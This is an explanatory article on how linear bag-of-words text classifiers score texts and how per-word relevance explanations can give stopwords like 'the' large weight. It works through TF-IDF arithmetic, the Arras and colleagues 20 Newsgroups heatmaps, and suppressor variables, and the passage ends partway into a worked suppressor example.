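# Why Linear Bag-of-Words Classifiers Assign Relevance to Stopwords, and How Per-Feature Explanations Differ from Per-Position Ones

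## How a linear bag-of-words classifier scores a text and how its score is explained

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam and not spam, or posts about medicine and posts about space travel. A linear bag-of-words classifier is one of the simplest kinds. It stores one number for each word in its vocabulary. To score a text, it multiplies the number for each word in the text by a measure of how often that word occurs there, then adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it puts the text in the category. The classifier is called "linear" because the score is a sum of these products, and "bag-of-words" because it ignores word order.

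A linear bag-of-words classifier scores a text by adding or subtracting a known amount for each word, so one can explain the score by colouring each word according to its contribution. Words such as "the" and "is" are often coloured along with "doctor" or "orbit". These are stopwords, very frequent words (mostly function words) that many programs delete before analysis on the assumption that they carry no information about the content. To find out why they are coloured, one has to trace how the score is calculated from the text and then how it is divided among the words.

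### From a sentence to a list of numbers

One example text is the sentence "this document is the second document", from a four-sentence practice corpus in *TfidfTransformer*, a manual page for scikit-learn, a free Python library of machine-learning tools. The other three sentences are "this is the first document", "and this is the third one" and "is this the first document".

A bag of words represents a text as one count for each distinct word in the corpus. Here "document" gets 2, and "this", "is", "the" and "second" get 1 each. The four remaining words of the corpus ("first", "and", "third", "one") get 0. In practice nearly all the counts are zero. As a typical case, scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* describes 10,000 emails that together use about 100,000 distinct words, with each email using between 100 and 1,000 of them. A word that did not appear in the training texts has no count,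 so the classifier ignores it.

Counting words discards their order. "This is the first document" and "is this the first document" have identical counts, so a classifier that uses only the counts gives the statement and the question the same score. Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well, such as "is this", keeps a little of the order but makes the vocabulary much larger.

Raw counts also favour words that occur everywhere. The usual remedy is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency", which multiplies each count by a factor that is larger the fewer texts contain the word. In scikit-learn's default version the factor is

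idf = 1 + ln((1 + n) / (1 + df)),

where n is the number of texts in the corpus and df the number of texts that contain the word. With n = 4, "second" occurs in one text and gets 1 + ln(5/2) = 1.916. "Document" occurs in three and gets 1 + ln(5/4) = 1.223, which its count of 2 turns into 2.446. "This", "is" and "the" occur in all four, so the logarithm is zero and the factor is exactly 1.

The leading 1 matters for stopwords because it keeps words found in every text from dropping out entirely. scikit-learn adds it for this reason, and *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) keeps it too. *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (Horn, Arras and colleagues, 2017) uses the plainer formula ln(n/df), which gives such words a value of 0, so they drop out before classification.

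Long texts have larger counts than short ones, so the program finally divides each value by the length of the vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. For the example, that is √(2.446² + 1.916² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 3.558. After the division, "document" has a value of 0.688, "second" has 0.539 and the three stopwords have 0.281 each, and the squares of the five values add up to 1. Each word's value now also depends on the other words in the text, so adding a sixth distinct word to the sentence would shrink the other five values.

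### The score and where the weights come from

Write x for this list of values. The classifier holds a second list, w, with one weight per word, and a single constant b, the bias. The score is

s = w·x + b,

meaning: multiply each value by the weight of its word, add up the products, then add the bias. The weights are the same for every text; only x changes. With several categories, the program keeps one list of weights and one bias for each, and picks the category with the highest score.

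Training uses texts with known categories to find the w and b that minimize a total. The first part of that total is a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the known categories. Let y be +1 for a text that belongs to the category and −1 for one that does not. A support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·s), which is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. Logistic regression uses ln(1 + e^(−y·s)), which keeps falling as the score moves further to the correct side but never reaches zero. The difference is unimportant for most purposes here.

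The second part of the total is a penalty on large weights, normally the sum of their squares times a constant. It keeps the procedure from using huge weights to fit chance patterns in the training texts. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* applies a squared penalty by default, and the linear SVM in scikit-learn's *Working With Text Data* also uses one.

A squared penalty shrinks weights but seldom makes one exactly zero, because its pull towards zero is proportional to the weight. At a weight of 0.001, the pull is a thousandth of what it is at a weight of 1, so a word that reduces the loss even slightly keeps a small weight. A penalty on the absolute values pulls with constant force however small the weight gets, so a weight drops to zero if it doesn't reduce the loss enough to offset the penalty. The lasso, which scikit-learn's *Generalized Linear Models* describes as a model with sparse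 coefficients, uses this second penalty.

The eli5 tutorial *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline* trains a logistic regression on posts from four internet newsgroups. eli5 is a Python tool that displays what classifiers have learned. scikit-learn counts 35,788 distinct words in the training posts of the same four groups. For each group, the numbers of positive and negative weights in the tutorial's output add up to 35,789, which is one weight for every word plus the bias. Every word, including every stopword, therefore has a nonzero weight.

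### Dividing the score among the words

Suppose a classifier for texts about record-keeping has a bias of −0.25 and the invented weights in the table below. How much of the score does each word account for?

The natural answer is weight times value, wᵢxᵢ, since those are the terms of the sum. Only the bias is left over. Arras and colleagues split it equally among the words present, which gives the relevance of word i as

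Rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ + b/D,

where D is the number of distinct words in the text that have an entry in the vocabulary. In the example D = 5, so each word takes on −0.05 of the bias.

| Word | Value xᵢ | Weight wᵢ | wᵢxᵢ | Relevance Rᵢ | Squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| document | 0.688 | 0.8 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.64 |
| the | 0.281 | 0.9 | 0.253 | 0.203 | 0.81 |
| second | 0.539 | 0.3 | 0.162 | 0.112 | 0.09 |
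| is | 0.281 | 0.1 | 0.028 | −0.022 | 0.01 |
| this | 0.281 | −0.2 | −0.056 | −0.106 | 0.04 |
| Sum | | | 0.937 | 0.687 | |

The products add up to 0.937, and adding the bias gives a score of 0.687. The five relevances also add up to 0.687, so they account for the score exactly.

The word "is" has a positive weight, so its presence raises the score, but its relevance is negative because its share of the bias outweighs its own small contribution. Horn and colleagues instead divide the bias by the size of the whole vocabulary, which is nine words in the toy corpus. This makes the relevance of "is" almost exactly zero and assigns a total of −0.111 to four words that do not occur in the sentence. eli5 does not divide the bias and prints it on a separate line. For a post about kidney stones, the words contribute +8.958 to the medicine score and the bias contributes −5.013, giving a score of 3.945.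 Under this convention, the relevance of "is" would be +0.028. All three methods rank the words of a text in the same order because each shifts every word's relevance by the same amount, but the sign of a weakly relevant word can depend on the method.

The formula is the simplest case of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to explain image classifiers, including neural networks, which compute their output in several layers. LRP starts from the output score and distributes it backward, layer by layer, to the inputs, keeping the total the same at every layer. A linear classifier has a single layer, so one step is enough.

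Bach and colleagues also point out that requiring relevances to add up to the score is a weak constraint. They construct a rule that meets it by dividing the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, which gives every share the sign of the score. In the example, this rule would give "this" a relevance of +0.037, counting it as evidence for the category despite its negative weight. So they also require positive relevance to mean evidence for the category and negative relevance to mean evidence against it. Weight times value meets this requirement, but adding a share of the bias can give small contributions the wrong sign, as it does with "is".

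### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis, an older way to explain a classifier, measures how steeply the score changes when one input changes a little. An input's sensitivity is the square of the score's slope with respect to that input. In a linear model the slope is the weight, so a word's sensitivity is wᵢ², as shown in the last column of the table.

Sensitivity does not depend on the text, so "the" has a sensitivity of 0.81 in any text, even one that does not contain it. Squaring also removes the sign, so "this", which counts against the category, differs from "second", which counts for it, only in having a smaller value. The ranking changes too. "The" ranks first by sensitivity, while "document" ranks first by relevance because it occurs twice and appears in fewer texts. The sensitivities add up to the squared length of the weight vector, which is not the score of any text.

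Horn and colleagues also advise against reading raw weights as a summary of a category, because a word can have a large weight and occur in hardly any of the category's texts. For an SVM that Arras and colleagues trained on newsgroup posts, relevance and sensitivity picked the same top word in 50.9% of cases on test posts from three of the groups, but the same top four words in only 1.6%.

### Word types and word positions

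A word position is a place in a text that holds one occurrence of a word. A word type is a distinct word in the vocabulary, however often it occurs. The example sentence has six word positions but only five word types, because "document" occurs at both the second and sixth positions.

The classifier has one entry for "document", so its explanation is a per-feature attribution, with a single value of 0.500 for the word. Colouring the sentence by these values gives both occurrences of "document" the same shade, whatever words are next to them. A reader who takes each shade as the contribution of that one occurrence will count "document" twice and get a total of 1.187 instead of 0.687. A neural network that processes the words in order can have a per-position attribution, which gives each occurrence its own value.

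### Faithful and plausible explanations

Readers tend to judge an explanation by whether it is plausible, meaning that it highlights the words a person would consider relevant. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. An explanation can have either property without the other.

eli5's *TextExplainer*, another tutorial for the same tool, contains a case of plausibility without faithfulness. It trains a classifier on fragments of four or five characters, and then explains one decision with a method that deletes whole words at random and records how the output changes. The result makes some sense at first sight, but the classifier works on fragments and the explanation is in terms of words. The tutorial's suggested check is to delete the highlighted words and run the classifier again. For a different classifier in the same tutorial, deleting "kidney", "stones",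 "pain" and three other words cut the probability of the medicine category from 0.995 to 0.376, which is decent evidence that those words mattered.

Even in a linear model, deleting a word measures something slightly different from its relevance. Relevance divides up the score of the text as it stands and does not predict the score of a shorter text. When "the" is removed from the example sentence, the program rescales the vector to length one, which increases the other four values. The score falls by about 0.22, to 0.462, whereas "the" has a relevance of 0.203 and a weight times value of 0.253.

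The table also contains the opposite case, an explanation that is faithful but not very plausible. "The" receives almost twice the relevance of "second", though hardly anyone would name it as a sign that a text is about record-keeping. Its weight of 0.9 was invented, but real classifiers produce the same kind of result. In the newsgroup tutorial, eli5 shows high weights on "do" and "my" in the medicine category, and Arras and colleagues found "the", "is" and "of" among the strongly coloured words when they explained their SVM's medicine score for a post. The explanation method can do very little to distort a linear classifier, because the relevances are the terms of the score itself plus equal shares of one constant, the bias. If "the" comes out as important, the cause must be its weight, its value or its share of the bias.

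## What the 20 Newsgroups experiment found, and the arithmetic behind it

Arras and colleagues trained the SVM and three neural networks on the same posts to see which kind of model has more readable explanations. The SVM's strongly coloured words for medicine included "the", "is" and "of". From the paper's formulas, we can calculate how much of a stopword's relevance comes from its value and its share of the bias, and how much must come from its weight.

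### The posts and the four classifiers

The posts come from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages to twenty internet discussion groups. Each group is one category, such as sci.med (medicine), sci.space (space travel) or rec.motorcycles, and the categories are about equal in size. Arras and colleagues used a version split by date, with 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 from a different period for testing.

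Before training, they removed each post's header (everything above the first blank line), numbers and punctuation, and kept only the first 400 words, which made the networks easier to train. They did not remove stopwords or strip word endings. For the SVM they also lowercased the text, so the name "Pat" and the verb "pat" count as the same word. The resulting vocabulary has 70,631 words, and the SVM has one weight per word for each of the twenty categories, or about 1.4 million weights.

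The other three classifiers are convolutional neural networks. Each network first replaces every word with an embedding, a list of 300 numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. Arras and colleagues took ready-made embeddings from word2vec, which learns them from text without category labels. The network then slides several hundred filters along the post. Each filter computes a weighted sum over one, two or three neighbouring words, and the network keeps only the filter's highest value in the post. A linear classifier turns those values into twenty scores.

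| Classifier | Words per filter | Number of filters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | none | none | 80.10% |
| Network 1 | 1 | 600 | 79.79% |
| Network 2 | 2 | 800 | 80.19% |
| Network 3 | 3 | 600 | 79.75% |

The best network beats the SVM by 0.09 percentage points, or about seven posts out of 7,532. Arras and colleagues attribute the small gap to the categories, whose vocabularies differ enough for a linear model to separate them. They also cite earlier work in which convolutional networks outperformed linear TF-IDF classifiers only on collections of millions of documents.

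None of the four models beat the best published accuracy on the collection at the time, which Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) give as 83.0% in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. They note that they were not trying to beat it. The models' similar accuracy helps when comparing explanations, since a difference between the heatmaps can't be due to one model being much worse at the task.

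### One post, explained for two categories

The main example is a single sci.space test post that both the SVM and the two-word network classify correctly. Arras and colleagues explained each model's scores for sci.space and sci.med, then coloured the words red for positive relevance and blue for negative. They scaled the depth of the colour to the largest relevance in the post, so a deeply shaded word has a large relevance compared with the post's other words, though it can still be small in absolute terms.

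In the SVM's heatmap for sci.med, "the", "is" and "of" have strong colours, red or blue. "Sickness", "mental" and "distress", which most people would take as at least weak signs of a medical topic, are blue, so they count against medicine. In the heatmap for sci.space, "weightlessness" has no colour because no training post contains it.

The network's heatmaps have fewer coloured words, and most of those relate to the topic. Arras and colleagues attribute this to the step that keeps only each filter's highest value, because a word that produces none of those values gets no relevance. The network can also give relevance to words absent from training, such as "weightlessness", since word2vec has embeddings for many of them, but a word without an embedding is represented by a list of zeros.

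The SVM's heatmap also makes stopwords more conspicuous than they should be, because it shows a word's total relevance at every occurrence. If "the" occurs twenty times, the heatmap shades each of the twenty occurrences as strongly as the total warrants.

The sci.med heatmap explains the score of a category the SVM didn't choose, since it correctly put the post in sci.space. If "the" had the same weight in all twenty categories, it would raise or lower every score equally and have no influence on the choice, but it could still be the most deeply coloured word in every heatmap. The word's effect on the choice between medicine and space depends on the difference between its weights for those two categories, and Arras and colleagues don't report the weights.

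The network's heatmap colours can be puzzling too. In the 2016 paper, Arras and colleagues explained the same post with a network of the same design and accuracy, and the word "ride" had strongly negative relevance for the categories other than rec.motorcycles. Among these twenty newsgroups, "ride" presumably indicates motorcycles, which makes it evidence against every other category, including space, even though it wouldn't be in ordinary English. The heatmaps still show a contrast between the two models, but it rests on one post, and the paper doesn't report how often stopwords outrank topical words across the test set.

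### The top words of a whole category

To look beyond a single post, Arras and colleagues listed the twenty most relevant words for each of three categories. For each category, they explained the score of every test post, whichever category the post belonged to, and ranked words by their highest relevance in any post. A word could therefore be listed because of high relevance in a single post.

In the preprint version by Arras and colleagues, the network's list for sci.space begins with "spacecraft" at 11.0, "orbit" at 10.8 and "NASA" at 8.6. Some words on the network's lists never occur in the training posts. Arras and colleagues write that the SVM "occasionally" gives high relevance to insignificant words, and they name four such words.

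| Word | Category | Place on the list | What Arras and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | sci.med | 20th | occurs 18 times in one sci.med test post |
| pat | sci.space | 7th | occurs in 16 training categories, but 54.1% of its occurrences are in sci.space |
| henry | sci.space | 13th | 79.1% of its 201 training occurrences are in sci.space |
| nicho | sci.space | 20th | occurs in nine training posts, all in sci.space |

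They explain "she" by its high count, and the three names by a high inverse document frequency or by their uneven spread across the categories. The explanation for the names holds up well. About 159 of the 201 occurrences of "henry" are in sci.space, so a classifier that gives it a positive weight for that category has learned a real pattern in these posts.

The names are probably those of people who wrote or received many messages. scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* warns that classifiers pick up the names and e-mail addresses of people who were posting at the time. Cutting off the header doesn't remove them, because they also occur in signatures and quoted messages. In scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a linear classifier for four of the newsgroups has "keith" as its top word for alt.atheism and "caltech" as its fifth. Both words occur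 in the address of Keith Schneider, whom another poster quotes. Once headers, signatures and quotations are removed, neither word is in the top five.

The eighteen occurrences of "she" explain why its relevance was so large in this post, but not why it was positive. For that, "she" must also have a positive weight for sci.med, since eighteen occurrences multiplied by a weight of zero would still be zero.

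Because the list records maxima, one post with eighteen occurrences of "she" is enough to put the word on it, even if "she" contributes almost nothing in the other 7,531 posts. Horn and colleagues instead add up a word's relevance over all the posts in a category, and scikit-learn's example multiplies each weight by the word's average value in the training posts. A single odd post influences a sum or an average much less than it influences a maximum.

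Arras and colleagues made a second set of lists using sensitivity, which for the SVM means ranking words by squared weight. They saw no difference in quality between the two sets. Since squared weights don't depend on counts or document frequencies, the weights probably have a large influence on which words top these lists. Within a single post, the counts matter much more.

### Why "the" can have a larger value than "orbit"

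Before normalisation, a word's value is its raw count times 1 + ln((1 + N) / (1 + n)), where N is the number of training posts and n is the number that contain the word. The leading 1 keeps this factor from falling below one. Arras and colleagues give this as part of the reason their SVM doesn't entirely ignore words like "the".

The factor also has an upper limit. With N = 11,314, a word found in only one training post gets 1 + ln(11,315/2), or 9.64, which is the highest factor any word in the SVM's vocabulary can have. A stopword that occurs ten times in a post has a value of at least 10 before normalisation, which is more than any word that occurs once can have.

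This example uses the real N, but the other numbers are invented. Suppose a 400-word post contains "the" 20 times (5% of its words) and "orbit" twice, and that 10,000 training posts contain "the" and 150 contain "orbit". The last two columns of the table use Horn and colleagues' simpler formula, ln(N/n), which has no leading 1.

| Word | Count | Training posts with the word | Factor with the leading 1 | Value | Factor without it | Value |
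|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 20 | 10,000 | 1.12 | 22.5 | 0.12 | 2.5 |
| orbit | 2 | 150 | 5.32 | 10.6 | 4.32 | 8.6 |

With the leading 1, "the" has a little over twice the value of "orbit". Leaving the bias aside, "the" therefore has the same relevance as "orbit" at less than half the weight. If "orbit" has a weight of 0.20 for some category, "the" matches its relevance with a weight of 0.095.

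This result depends on both the count and the lower limit. "The" occurs ten times as often as "orbit", while the factor for "orbit" is only 4.7 times as large, so the product of count and factor is larger for "the". Without the leading 1, the factor for "orbit" would be 35 times as large as the factor for "the", and "the" would need 3.5 times the weight of "orbit" to match it. The 1s inside the logarithm have almost no effect here. scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.TfidfTransformer* describes a version without them, 1 + ln(N/n), which also has a minimum of 1.

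In a short post the result can be the opposite. If "the" and "orbit" occur once each, their values are 1.12 and 5.32, so the weight of "the" would have to be almost five times that of "orbit" for the two words to contribute equally. As a post gets longer, the count of "the" grows roughly in proportion to its length, while many topical words still occur only once or twice. Stopwords should therefore be most prominent in long posts, at least up to the 400-word cut-off.

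A large value also reduces the training penalty for using a word. Training penalizes the square of each weight, and a word with twice the value needs only half the weight to make the same contribution. In the example, the penalty for a given contribution is about 4.5 times smaller for "the" than for "orbit". The lower limit on the factor can therefore affect the learned weights too, although it can't by itself explain why "the" gets a nonzero weight, which the next section covers.

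### What length normalisation changes

Length normalisation divides every value in a post by the same number, so the value for "the" is still 2.1 times the value for "orbit" afterwards. Normalisation therefore does not cause one word to outrank another within a post.

It does change the size of the values, and to estimate by how much, we need to know roughly how many distinct words a post has. In scikit-learn's *Real world datasets*, posts from a few of the newsgroups have 159 on average. The posts Arras and colleagues used probably have somewhat fewer, since they removed the headers and shortened long posts, but 159 is good enough for an estimate.

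Let the invented post have 159 distinct words, namely "the", "orbit" and 157 others with a value of 5 each. The length of the vector is then

√(22.5² + 10.6² + 157 × 5²) ≈ 67.4.

After division, "the" has a value of 0.333, "orbit" has 0.158 and each of the others has 0.074. "The" makes up 11% of the squared length. Without it, the value of "orbit" would be 0.167, or 6% higher.

Because of normalisation, pasting the whole post in twice would double every count but leave the final values unchanged. The value for "the" depends on how often it occurs relative to the other words, so its twenty occurrences count for less in a post that also repeats its topical words many times.

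Normalisation favours short posts in the category lists. If all the words in a post have equal values, each value after division is 0.5 in a four-word post and 0.079 in a 159-word post. The same weight therefore produces about six times as much relevance in the four-word post, before the bias is included. Arras and colleagues mention 25 test posts that have one word or none left after their preparation of the text, and a word on its own always has a value of 1. They don't report how long the posts behind the lists were, so some of the top words may rank highly because they came from a short post.

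### What the equal share of the bias changes

Finally, each of the D distinct words in the post gets an equal share of the bias, b/D. The shares are equal for no deep reason. Arras and colleagues divided the biases inside the network the same way in the 2016 paper and wrote that they did so "for convenience".

The calculation for the invented post uses an assumed bias of −1, which is plausible because about nineteen out of twenty training posts lie outside any given category, and the SVM's loss is zero for those posts once they score −1 or lower. Each word's share of the bias is −1/159, or −0.0063. With a weight of 0.1, "the" has a relevance of 0.0333 − 0.0063 = 0.0270. With a weight of 0.2, "orbit" has a relevance of 0.0316 − 0.0063 = 0.0253, so "the" still has the higher relevance despite having half the weight.

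A stopword gets some relevance from its share of the bias, even if its weight is zero. But every other word in the post gets the same share, so the bias can't explain why "the" stands out. If the bias were the main source of colour, the whole post would have a uniform tint.

The share can turn weakly positive words negative, as it did with "is" in the record-keeping example. Here, each of the 157 other words has a value of 0.074 and needs a weight above 0.085 to end up with positive relevance.

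The effect can be larger than these small numbers suggest. One version of eli5's newsgroup tutorial explains the post about kidney stones using a logistic regression on TF-IDF values. The words add 6.788 to the medicine score and the bias subtracts 5.203. Without its header and signature, the post has 48 distinct words when scikit-learn splits the text in its usual way. If all of them are in the vocabulary, the average word contributes 0.141 and each share of the bias is −0.108. Under the rule of Arras and colleagues, a word would have to contribute more than three quarters of the average to avoid being colored blue, even though the classifier correctly recognizes the post as medical.

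The average relevance is the score divided by D, so it is negative whenever the score is negative. Scores are normally negative for categories that a text doesn't belong to. Explaining a space post's score for medicine will therefore tend to produce a lot of blue.

### The medical words that counted against medicine

The bias may therefore explain the negative relevance of "sickness", "mental" and "distress". Their weights for sci.med could be positive but too small to offset the negative share of the bias.

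That would explain a pale blue but hardly a strong one. In the invented post, a word with a weight of zero has a relevance of −0.0063, less than a quarter the size of the relevance of "the". A positive weight would make the blue paler still. A deeper blue requires a negative weight, because counts, document-frequency factors and vector lengths are never negative and can't change the sign. Whichever of "the", "is" and "of" counted strongly against medicine must therefore have had negative weights. Their high counts and the lower limit on the document-frequency factor explain how a modest weight became a large relevance.

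Arras and colleagues call the negative relevance of the three medical words a mistake but don't identify its cause. They don't give the words' weights or their counts by category, though they looked up such counts for "henry" and "pat". They come closest to an explanation when they remark that a bag of words treats all words as equally different from one another. An SVM that has learned a high weight for "disease" can't use the similarity in meaning to set the weight for "sickness", so it has to rely on the training posts that contain "sickness". If there are only a few of those, and most belong to other newsgroups, the weight for medicine can easily come out negative.

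People also write about sickness outside medical newsgroups, as in this post from sci.space. If the sci.space training posts also discussed sickness in orbit, the SVM could reasonably have learned a negative weight for "sickness" in the medicine class, however odd that looks in a heatmap. Counting the training posts that contain the word in each of the twenty categories, and printing its weight next to the bias, would largely settle whether this happened.

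## Why a classifier learns non-zero weights for stopwords

A stopword can stand out in an explanation only if training has given it a non-zero weight. This can happen because the word is more common in one category than in the others, either in general or just by chance in the training posts. A word that is equally common in every category can also get a non-zero weight if its count helps the classifier correct the count of another word. The heatmap can look the same in all three cases, but the relevance means something different in each.

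### When a weight is exactly zero

Take a logistic regression with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. At the end of training, no small change to a weight can lower the total of loss and penalty, so the slope of that total with respect to each weight is zero. Solving for the weight of word j gives

wⱼ = (1/λ) Σᵢ yᵢ qᵢ xᵢⱼ.

The sum runs over the training posts, yᵢ is +1 or −1 as before, and xᵢⱼ is the value of word j in post i. qᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(yᵢsᵢ)) is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong answer for post i. So each post in the category pushes the weight up, each other post pushes it down, and a post pushes harder the larger its qᵢ is.

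The weight is zero only if the two sides balance exactly. They balance for a word that has the same value in every post, because the bias (which the penalty normally excludes) already provides any constant part of the score. But the value of "the" varies from post to post, so an exact balance would be a coincidence. In an SVM, posts that score well beyond the margin contribute nothing to the sum, so a rare word that occurs only in such posts gets a weight of zero. "The" occurs in nearly every post, so it can't get a zero weight this way.

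Each qᵢ depends on the whole score of the post, so the weight of one word depends on the weights of all the others. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) similarly write in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that a weight in a linear model of brain activity reflects "a predictor's contribution in the context of the rest of the model", not how well that predictor would do alone.

### Function words that differ between categories

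The classic evidence that function words can separate texts comes from a dispute over who wrote some of the Federalist Papers. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published these 85 essays under a shared pen name in 1787 and 1788 to support the proposed US Constitution. Historians long disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison had written twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace (1964), in *Inference and Disputed Authorship*, measured how often each man used certain words in essays of known authorship, then used those rates to calculate the odds for the disputed ones. They were wary of words such as "war", whose frequency depends on an essay's subject, and relied heavily on function words. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison roughly once in five thousand. The odds favoured Madison for all twelve.

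A simplified version of the calculation has the same form as a linear classifier. Suppose each author scatters "upon" through his essays at random at his own constant rate, and that the two authors are equally likely beforehand. If an essay of n thousand words contains "upon" k times, the logarithm of the odds in favour of Hamilton is

k·ln(3/0.2) − n·(3 − 0.2) = 2.71k − 2.8n.

The weight of "upon" is thus 2.71. A 2,000-word essay with no "upon" scores −5.6, which gives odds of about 270 to 1 for Madison, while one with two occurrences has close to even odds. Mosteller and Wallace preferred a model in which words cluster in some essays, which makes the odds less extreme. Even so, deleting "upon" as a stopword would discard some of the best evidence of who wrote an essay.

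Topic and situation also affect which function words people use. People who post to a medical newsgroup often ask about their own symptoms, which would explain the high weights eli5 showed for "my" and "do" in the medicine category. In gender classification, "he" and "she", which are on most stopword lists, can be among the most informative words in a sentence. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) mentions a gender-balanced text dataset made for this task.

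In newsgroups, topic and authorship are hard to separate. If a few people wrote much of sci.space, the classifier can learn how often they use "the" and "of" along with their names. The difference in stopword use is real in these posts, and an explanation that reports it is correct, but the weight may be useless for posts by other people. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives watermarks as an example of the same problem in images. (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence.) A classifier that relies on a watermark can do worse on new images that lack it.

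### Differences that arise by chance

Suppose a word has nothing to do with either of two equally large categories and occurs in 100 training posts. Each of those posts is equally likely to belong to either category, so the expected split is 50–50, but the probability of an exact 50–50 split is only 8%. In the other 92% of cases, the word occurs in more posts from one category than the other, and splits such as 55–45 are common. A word that occurs in only one post always occurs in only one category.

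A text classifier can fit chance patterns in many words. The SVM of Arras and colleagues, for example, has about six times as many words as training posts. The effect is visible even with a few dozen features. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated artificial images of 64 pixels in which no pixel was related to the category. They trained a logistic regression without a penalty on 800 images at a time. It classified about 60% of the training images correctly and 50% of new images, the rate expected from guessing.

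A penalty on squared weights tends to spread weight over many words. If ten words always had identical values, putting a weight of 1 on one of them would give a penalty of 1, while putting 0.1 on each would produce the same scores with a penalty of 0.1. Real words never have identical values, but they do overlap. If "which" happens to be frequent in the training posts that contain "orbit", the classifier will tend to give "which" a little of the weight that "orbit" would otherwise have. The lasso, which penalizes absolute values, tends to concentrate weight on fewer words. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that it may arbitrarily keep one of two equally informative predictors and drop the other, so a weight of zero doesn't prove that a word is uninformative.

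Some of the relevance of "the" could be due to chance, but chance differences between categories are proportionally much smaller for very frequent words than for rare ones. Suppose the count of "the" varies from post to post with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 12, and each of two categories has 500 training posts. The difference between the two category averages then has a standard error of 12 × √(2/500) = 0.76 occurrences, or about 4% of the mean. By contrast, a word that occurs in only ten posts will split 7–3 or more unevenly between the categories about a third of the time by chance. This calculation assumes that posts are independent, but members of a newsgroup quote one another and write several messages in the same thread, which makes accidental differences larger than it suggests.

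Retraining the classifier on different posts can test whether a stopword's weight arose by chance. A weight with a lasting cause should come out roughly the same, while one that arose by chance is as likely to change sign as to keep it. Accuracy on new posts is a weaker test, because a classifier can be accurate even with thousands of chance weights that mostly cancel out.

### A word that cancels noise

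The remaining reason is the least intuitive, since the word gets a weight that is neither an accident nor a sign of any link to the category. Let z be +1 for texts in the category and −1 for the others. The classifier can't observe z directly. It has two features,

x₁ = z + noise and x₂ = noise,

where the noise is the same random number in both and has nothing to do with z. The feature x₁ contains information about the category, but the noise obscures it. The feature x₂ contains no information about the category at all. Give x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1, and the score is

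x₁ − x₂ = z + noise − noise = z,

which is right every time. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, x₁ alone gets 84% of texts right and x₂ alone gets 50%, yet together they get 100%. A feature like x₂ is a suppressor.

Usually the noise in the two features is only partly shared. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues work out this case for normally distributed noise. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the noise in x₁ and x₂, and let c be the correlation between them, which is 1 if the two always move together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions. The best possible linear classifier has the weights

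w₁ = α, w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂.

The number α scales both weights, and any positive value leads to the same decisions. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues choose α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²), which gives the pair of weights a length of one.

The ratio c·s₁/s₂ is the coefficient that best predicts the noise in x₁ from x₂, which consists only of noise. The classifier subtracts this prediction, c·(s₁/s₂)·x₂, from x₁. This leaves z plus noise with variance s₁²(1 − c²), which is smaller than the original s₁² unless c is zero. If c is zero, x₂ doesn't help and gets no weight.

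Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues plot an example with s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8. A classifier that uses only x₁ would be right 86.8% of the time, and subtracting about 1.01 times x₂ raises this to 96.9%. The suppressor, x₂, therefore has a slightly larger weight in absolute value than x₁, the feature that carries the information. In another of their examples, with s₁² = 1, s₂² = 0.15 and c = −0.8, its weight is more than twice as large. Selecting features by absolute weight would keep the suppressor ahead of x₁ in both examples.

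Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) conclude more broadly in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that the noise a linear model has to cancel largely determines the direction of its weights. If x₂ were twice the noise in x₁, the weights would become 1 and −0.5, although nothing about the category had changed.

They also show how noise affects an explanation that multiplies weight by value. Suppose z is 1 and the noise is 3. Then x₁ is 4 and contributes +4, while x₂ is 3 and contributes −3. The noise cancels in the total, which is 1, but remains in each contribution. So x₂ looks like strong evidence against the category, and x₁ looks four times as strong as the information it contains.

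### How "the" could act as a suppressor

Document length is an obvious source of shared noise in text. In an invented example, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic exact, a classifier identifies medical posts from raw word counts. Medical posts contain "doctor" twice per hundred words, and other posts contain it once. Every post contains "the" five times per hundred words, and both categories have the same mix of short and long posts.

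| Post | Words | "doctor" | "the" | Score: "doctor" − 0.3 × "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, medical | 100 | 2 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Long, medical | 400 | 8 | 20 | +2.0 |
| Short, other | 100 | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Long, other | 400 | 4 | 20 | −2.0 |

The count of "doctor" alone can't separate the two categories, because a long post about something else contains the word more often than a short medical one. No cut-off on that count classifies more than three of the four posts correctly. The counts of "the" are the same in both categories, so that word alone classifies only half of the posts correctly. With a weight of 1 on "doctor" and −0.3 on "the", the classifier gets all four right. The count of "the" serves as a measure of length, so the classifier in effect tests whether "doctor" is frequent for a post of that length.

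In the explanation of the long medical post, "doctor" has a relevance of +8 and "the" has −6. A heatmap would show "the" in deep blue, as though it were strong evidence against medicine.

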